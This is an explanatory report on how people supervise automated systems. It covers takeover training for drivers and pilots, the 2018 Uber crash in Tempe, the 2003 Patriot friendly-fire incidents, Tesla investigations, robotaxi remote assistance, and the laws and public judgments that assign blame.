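In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an automated aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures changed people's behaviour more than periods when the aid worked well. A few well-chosen failures might therefore train operators better than many hours of uneventful supervision.

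The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, its term for the tendency behind omission and commission errors. The Berlin experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposure to missed faults was useful in those experiments, but the reduction was in one kind of error in one setting.

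### Practising takeovers

Practice has a more reliable effect on how quickly people take over, as the meta-analysis of takeover times showed. It is harder to tell whether practice also keeps people from trusting the car too much.

Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016), in *Fully Automated Driving*, gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with an automated car in a simulator, then had them take over in an emergency. Among drivers with simple practice, those who trusted the car more reacted more slowly, but the researchers found no such correlation among drivers with elaborate practice. They concluded that fuller practice could reduce the harm done by excessive trust. A practised driver may respond to a takeover request by habit, before trust in the car can affect the response.

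The evidence for this is indirect. The correlation was significant in one group of about 35 people and not significant in another, but that does not establish that the two correlations differ. The result also concerns an emergency in which the driver had to take back control, so it is weak evidence of whether trusting drivers would notice a silent failure.

Practice can also change how useful a warning is. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) had 45 people watch videos of a moving car and press buttons in response to takeover requests. Some requests indicated whether the person would have to change lane or speed, and others only that something was coming. In half of the trials, participants were interrupted, as they might be by a ringing phone, and had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before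 they could respond to the driving task.

People responded to specific requests in an average of 585 milliseconds, compared with 628 for general ones. The interruption reduced this advantage from 50 to 37 milliseconds. The advantage was greatest at the start of the session and shrank with practice, but never vanished. The interruption's effect appeared only after about a fifth of the session and was gone by about halfway. Berger and colleagues had expected it to do most harm at the beginning, when people had practised least.

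A specific request may therefore help most on a driver's first takeover, which could also be the most dangerous one. But a car at 110 km/h travels only 1.3 metres in 43 milliseconds. Participants also made errors in about 1% of trials, so the task left almost no room for better decisions. Repeating button presses within a session is also very different from taking a course and applying what it taught months later.

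*Driver training for future automated vehicles* describes a British simulator study of experienced drivers in a Level 3 car. One group received behavioural training that included a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover", and the other read an operating manual. The drivers with behavioural training were more measured and understood the car's capabilities and limits better. The routine is meant to slow drivers down enough to notice the traffic beside them, which some miss even when they take the wheel on time. But if the extra checks take two seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres in that time. A driver has time for the checks after a ten-second takeover request, but probably not when the car drifts towards a barrier without warning.

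### Drills without an announcement

Airline pilots practise emergencies far more than drivers do, and their experience shows that practice itself can go wrong. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three events covered in their regular training: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both as they had practised them and in less predictable circumstances.

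The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events came in their familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. A pilot who knows that a stall is coming doesn't need to recognise it or choose among responses. The drill therefore practises recovery but not recognition, and a good score in it overstates how well the pilot would do in flight.

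Surprise could have disrupted even well-trained pilots, so this comparison alone doesn't show that different training would have helped. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested whether it would in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a largely unfamiliar simulated aircraft. Ten practised in a predictable, unvarying way, while the other ten practised the same problems in a varied, less predictable way. All of them then faced a surprise scenario that required what they had learned.

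Pilots with the varied training took longer to identify failures during practice, but they understood and handled the surprise scenario better. The two groups did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or in two control tests, which makes calmness or skill a less likely explanation for the result. In varied practice, pilots have to work out what has gone wrong each time, so they learn to connect symptoms with causes. Pilots who know which failure is coming can skip that step. Each group had only ten pilots, and the test contained only one surprise.

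The slower practice is awkward for instructors because trainees perform worse during it, even though it prepares them better. Research has found a similar pattern in error management training, where instructors let trainees explore a task, make mistakes and learn from them. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies and found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations over other training. The advantage rose to 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from the ones trainees had practised. Those trainees learned from their own mistakes, whereas a supervisor has to learn from a machine's. The larger advantage on unfamiliar tasks may still be relevant to supervisors, who usually face unfamiliar problems because engineers tend to fix the familiar ones.

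A varied drill for the driver of the partly automated car might include twenty lane closures, three of which the car mishandles. In one it doesn't slow, in another it slows but stays in the closed lane, and in the third it moves over into a lorry's path. She wouldn't know beforehand which three these were, and she would have to leave the car alone at the other seventeen.

### More interventions or better ones

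A course can make operators intervene more often without making them better at telling a failing machine from a working one. In signal detection terms, such a course lowers the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged. Suppose supervisor B from the earlier comparison, who caught 14 of the 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, could take either of two courses, and either would raise that number to 18.

| | Failures caught | Unnecessary interventions | Loss if each costs 1 | Loss if each costs 10 |
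|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 | 10 | 610 | 700 |
| After a course that only lowers the criterion | 18 | 58 | 258 | 780 |
| After a course that raises d′ | 18 | 10 | 210 | 300 |

The penalty for each missed failure is again 100. If unnecessary interventions carry a small penalty, lowering the criterion brings most of the benefit and is a legitimate aim of training. If the penalty is large, the same course makes the supervisor's performance worse. An examiner who tested the trainees only on failures would see 90% for both courses.

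Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, ran an online test that illustrates the difficulty. They paired 96 drivers by age, how far they felt in control of events on the road and, where possible, gender. Both drivers in each pair read a manual, and one also took the video course. Before and after, all the drivers judged whether it was safe to switch on the automation in 20 clips.

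The average score rose from 9.77 to 17.77 with the course and from 11.08 to 13.85 with the manual alone. This is a large difference, but 17 of the 20 clips in the second test were unsafe, so a driver who answered "no" every time would have scored 17. The course also used 17 unsafe clips out of 20 and gave the answer after each one, which could have taught people that "no" was usually right. The researchers did not report scores for the three safe clips separately.

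Drivers' explanations suggest that they learned more than caution. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought the automation was safe in a clip with poor lane markings. After training, 39 drivers in the course group and 24 in the manual-only group correctly gave the markings as their reason for leaving the automation off. In the simulator experiment, trained drivers still used the automation when it was safe. Drivers switched it on in 27 of 30 safe drives after the course, 24 of 30 after reading the manual, and 27 of 30 without training. Greater caution alone would probably have reduced use more, although 30 drives per group are too few to rule out a modest shift.

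### How long the benefit lasts, and whether it reaches the road

Merriman's online participants took their second test after a five-minute break, and her simulator drivers had a similar pause, but a driver may not meet a serious failure until a year after buying the car. Sauer's one-week delay is unusually long among the experiments on exposure to failure, and in that study the test session itself erased differences in trust. Merriman and colleagues cite research in which people retained more after a month when they had learned actively than when they had only read. This would favour the video course, but they did not test it.

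Besides forgetting their training, drivers come to trust the car through experience. A driver who sees the car handle 500 closures after completing a course learns to think of it as reliable. If the car really has become more reliable, she should relax a little. But a software update can also remove a limit she learned about or introduce one she didn't. An instructor can't correct for these changes after the course has ended, which is an argument for Boelhouwer's in-car tutor or regular refresher sessions.

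Transfer from the simulator to the road is just as uncertain. Participants lose only a mark for a wrong decision in the simulator, so they may take risks they would avoid on a motorway. Merriman and colleagues raise this possibility for both of their experiments. Participants also know that researchers have arranged something for them to notice, which makes them more suspicious than a commuter. These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the simulator results which is stronger on the road.

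A particular weakness of manuals is that drivers often don't read them in full. In Merriman's simulator study, drivers had 45 minutes to read the manual, but most used about 15. Of the participants who said they had read their own car's manual, 57% had read less than half of it. The study's result for the manual therefore shows how well it can work when drivers read it.

The first failure a person faces is also the most informative test of their training, but the test works only once because people learn from it. If a course raised the share of people who caught their first failure from 70% to 90%, researchers would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and most of the experiments here had between 10 and 24.

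### What test drivers and remote operators have to learn

Companies that test automated cars have more reason to train supervisors than carmakers have to train customers, and regulators have required this training. Before the April 2026 revision, California's testing rules required instruction in the automated system's capabilities and limitations, including time behind the wheel with an experienced driver. They also required defensive driving training, with practice at recovering from hazardous situations. For tests with nobody in the driver's seat, the company had to certify that its remote operators held the right licence and had enough training to do the job safely, but it could decide what that training contained.

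Under Britain's code of practice for trials, which is guidance and not law, safety drivers should similarly understand the technology's capabilities and limitations and know the vehicle, preferably from experience on a test track. Such requirements cover knowledge and recovery but are much less specific about recognising a failure that comes without warning, which Casner's pilots found hardest.

Remote assistants need somewhat different training, because they seldom have to react quickly and the main danger is approving a bad plan. An assistant who reads a message such as "blocked by parked vehicle" is much like someone using a diagnostic aid. If the vehicle is actually waiting in a queue at a level crossing, following the message is a commission error. The Berlin results suggest that practising with vehicles that fail to call for help would do little to prevent this error, and that assistants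 should also practise with vehicles that call for help but give the wrong reason. AVSC's guidance on training and assessing remote assistants is voluntary, so companies can still take different approaches.

A final assessment needs many episodes because failures are rare. If a trainee catches 14 of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 46% to 88%. When one episode in 50 contains a failure, even that rough estimate takes 1,000 episodes. An examiner can save time by putting failures in half of the episodes. This is a reasonable way to estimate d′, which should depend little on how common failures are, but the trainee will soon begin to expect failures and lower her criterion. To find out how readily she would intervene at work, the examiner would still have to let her supervise long stretches with almost no failures.

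## What accidents, deployments and rules show about human backup

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that neither inexperience nor poor knowledge of the system contributed to the crash. More training on the car's limits would therefore probably not have prevented it.

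### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor records and footage from an inward-facing camera. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 72 km/h on a lit road at night.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
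|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her several times and never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency but holds back braking, with no alert | Looking down |
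| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian in time but did not correctly predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a marked crossing only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

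By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had identified the danger, but Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies but gave her no alert during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely.

That last rule does not account for the benefit of a slower collision. Judging from the recorded speeds, braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, if the brakes had responded at once. With the system's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have fallen only to about 56 km/h.

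The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 72 km/h to travel 530 metres.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The shorter estimate starts from the point where the car left a bend, 74 metres before the impact. From there, the operator could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds. That limit is probably a little too strict, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, and a braking car covers less ground in the same time than one at constant speed. A calculation based on distance gives about 2.6 seconds, minus the short time the brakes need to take effect.

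Both figures are slightly below the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, so even a watchful operator might not have stopped completely. But Uber told its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should have made them quicker than average. Even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Supervisors could have watched the recordings from inside the cars but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one, while companies such as Cruise used two.

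Uber told investigators that its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, but it made this claim already knowing the details of the crash. In an independent test, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Patriot crews in 2003

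The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US units fired in 11 engagements, including these two, and the other nine hit real ballistic missiles.

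In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These two modes correspond to steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

In the first incident, the system misidentified the Tornado. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the crew as firing in self-defence on the system's recommendation. The crew decided to fire, but they had little basis for questioning the identification.

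The second shows how an attempt to restore human control can fail. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired, but the system stayed in automatic mode. When electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The director didn't know or had forgotten that the units below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

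An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In his 2007 report, he traces the problem to earlier decisions. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Training emphasised routine drills, and inexperienced people often filled key positions. The board itself concluded that the crews' training had been too limited for such a deadly weapon.

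Hawley had argued against using the automatic mode since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, and some of the evidence is classified. The often-repeated error rate of 18% is based on two errors in only 11 cases. It counts only the occasions when Patriot fired, so it doesn't show how much danger a passing friendly aircraft was in.

The Army could not have returned every decision to the crew because, as Hawley accepts, ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. But automatic mode was almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) make much the same point as Bainbridge about the tasks automation leaves to operators, and add that when those tasks don't fit together, operators can't form a good mental model of the system.

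### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Crashes in privately owned cars resemble the Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe more than the Patriot missile friendly-fire incidents. The NTSB found that drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reached a similar conclusion about many more crashes. In April 2024, it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most people can take over within five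 seconds, so many of these drivers probably had enough time to do so.

NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design, which checked drivers' attention too weakly for the wide range of conditions in which they could use it. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether those changes were sufficient. In October 2025, it opened another into reports that Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes, though opening an investigation is not a finding of fault.

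We can learn little from these figures about how often supervision works, because a driver who takes over in time usually leaves no crash to investigate. Comparisons between brands don't show this either. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites an analysis by the car-search company iSeeCars in which Tesla had the highest fatal crash rate of any brand, at 5.6 per billion vehicle miles. That rate includes crashes in manual driving, so it can't isolate the effect of automation.

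### Remote assistants and safety monitors

A robotaxi with no driver can't rely on a remote person to catch a silent failure within a few seconds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its remote staff as advisers. According to the company, they can answer a query from the car or propose a path, but the car's software usually decides whether to follow the advice.

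Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. On those figures, an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. Near the upper end, cars would often have had to wait unless another assistant was free.

The New York Times reported separately that Cruise's staff intervened every 4 to 8 kilometres and that the company employed about one and a half operations workers per car. The two staffing ratios don't necessarily conflict, because a company needs several shifts to keep one assistant on duty and its operations staff also do other jobs.

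A Cruise crash the previous month exposed a weakness that more assistants would probably not have fixed. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. It did this by itself within seconds, so remote staff had hardly any time to prevent it. Level 4 cars are supposed to reach a safe stop without human help, but this one injured the pedestrian further while trying to do so. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

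Some companies keep a person in the car instead. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. The employee could see the road without the delay of a video link, but had no pedals and could not easily steer from that side of the car. If the car approached the cones without slowing, the employee might be able to stop it but could not easily drive around them.

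### Soft and hard protection

A machine can also override a person. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, distinguishes soft protection, which the driver can override, from hard protection, which the driver cannot. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. Soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. With hard protection, the driver's steering has no effect for a while.

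Inagaki and Sheridan used probabilities to compare hard and soft protection. Hard protection prevents the accident if the computer detects the driver's intention to change lanes and recognises the danger, while soft protection also requires the driver to give way. Hard protection therefore prevents at least as many accidents, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer wrongly detects danger.

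An invented example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose the computer detects 95% of intended lane changes and judges the traffic correctly 95% of the time, and four out of five drivers give way when the wheel stiffens. If 100 out of 100,000 attempted lane changes would cause a crash, hard protection prevents about 90 of those crashes and soft protection about 72. But hard protection also blocks about 4,700 safe lane changes, which soft protection only makes harder.

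If a crash has a loss of 1,000, hard protection is better only if the average loss from a blocked lane change is less than about 3.8. Being stuck behind a lorry for a minute is probably a smaller loss than that. But if the driver was swerving to avoid cones that the computer had missed, blocking the manoeuvre could cause a crash. If more than about one in 260 blocked manoeuvres led to a crash, soft protection would be better even if all the other blocked lane changes caused no loss.

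Drivers seem to care about this difference. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, people readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were reluctant to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do more easily than one forbidding what they want to do. Their preference may therefore be partly about autonomy, but on a real road, where computers make mistakes, it would also be justified on safety grounds.

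Inagaki notes that Japanese authorities also worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car handled every emergency. Carmakers there limited automatic braking to reducing the damage from a collision instead of preventing it, almost the reverse of Uber's rule. Inagaki doubted that emergency braking would make drivers stop paying attention, because it acts for only a few seconds, too short a time to do anything else useful. His argument is weaker for a driver who already wants to read a message and sees automatic braking as a safeguard.

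### What the rules ask of the supervisor

Traffic law has traditionally given the driver final authority over the vehicle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki quotes, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Japan's guidelines for driver assistance likewise recommended that the driver be able to override the system while it is acting.

United Nations Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, applies this approach to what it calls driver control assistance systems, which are broadly Level 2. The driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the driving. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly strong warnings if not, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. The driver can override the system at any time. A car that met these requirements would probably have interrupted a 26-second look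 at a phone, but a driver whose eyes are on the road could still fail to notice what is there.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person in a vehicle that the government has authorised as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company behind the feature is responsible. The user must stay fit to drive and respond to takeover requests, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. Companies that run vehicles without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to oversee them. Drivers of Level 2 cars get no immunity and remain fully responsible, but the Act makes it an offence to market these cars in a way that could confuse people about whether they drive themselves.

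California also treats Level 2 and driverless cars differently. The driver of a Level 2 car is legally an ordinary driver, while the new police notices about a driverless car go to its manufacturer. Companies that test autonomous cars in the state need a permit and trained operators. Arizona had no comparable approval process at the time of the Tempe crash, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor.

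The British approach fits the evidence on attention better because it doesn't punish people for not watching the car when the law allows them to stop. It depends on the authorisation process, however. If the government approves a car that fails without alerting the user, the user has no duty to notice the failure, and nobody else is there to take over.

### Who gets the blame

People don't always assign blame according to these legal divisions. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked participants to read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility.

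In some stories, the main driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the second driver intervened and steered into her. Participants mainly blamed the driver who intervened, and their ratings did not differ significantly between humans (an average of 53.4) and machines (49.8).

In other cases, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Both had made an error, but participants gave the human a rating about 17 points higher than the machine in the first study and 13 points higher in the second. They also gave a machine in the main role a lower rating when a human was supposed to supervise it (57.2) than when another machine was (68.0), although it had behaved identically.

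Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may underreact to faults in cars with shared control, and that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. The ratings give this some support, but part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. In the all-machine car, both errors could be the manufacturer's, so participants had good reason to rate it more harshly. The effect also disappeared in a third study, in which every option would have killed someone. The stories were brief, whereas a jury would hear how long the hazard was visible and what the driver was doing.

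In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. These outcomes match the pattern in the experiments, but she had been watching a television show, so a court could have reached the same result without any bias towards machines.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond blame after a crash, because drivers of Level 2 cars carry legal and moral responsibility without the stable information, training or control they would need to exercise it. Their evidence includes interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom misunderstood the hands-on-wheel check or found it easy to defeat. They also cite a study of 26 professional safety drivers who learned to brake or take over early because they expected the software to make mistakes. Intervening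 early prevents crashes but can hide the software's faults from the manufacturer and regulators.

The interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. Some users also knowingly broke the rules, which is hard to blame on a lack of information. The argument fits the Patriot crews better than the operator in Tempe, who knew the system and needed only to watch the road. Even so, Uber expected her to stay alert alone on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times, and rarely checked whether she did.
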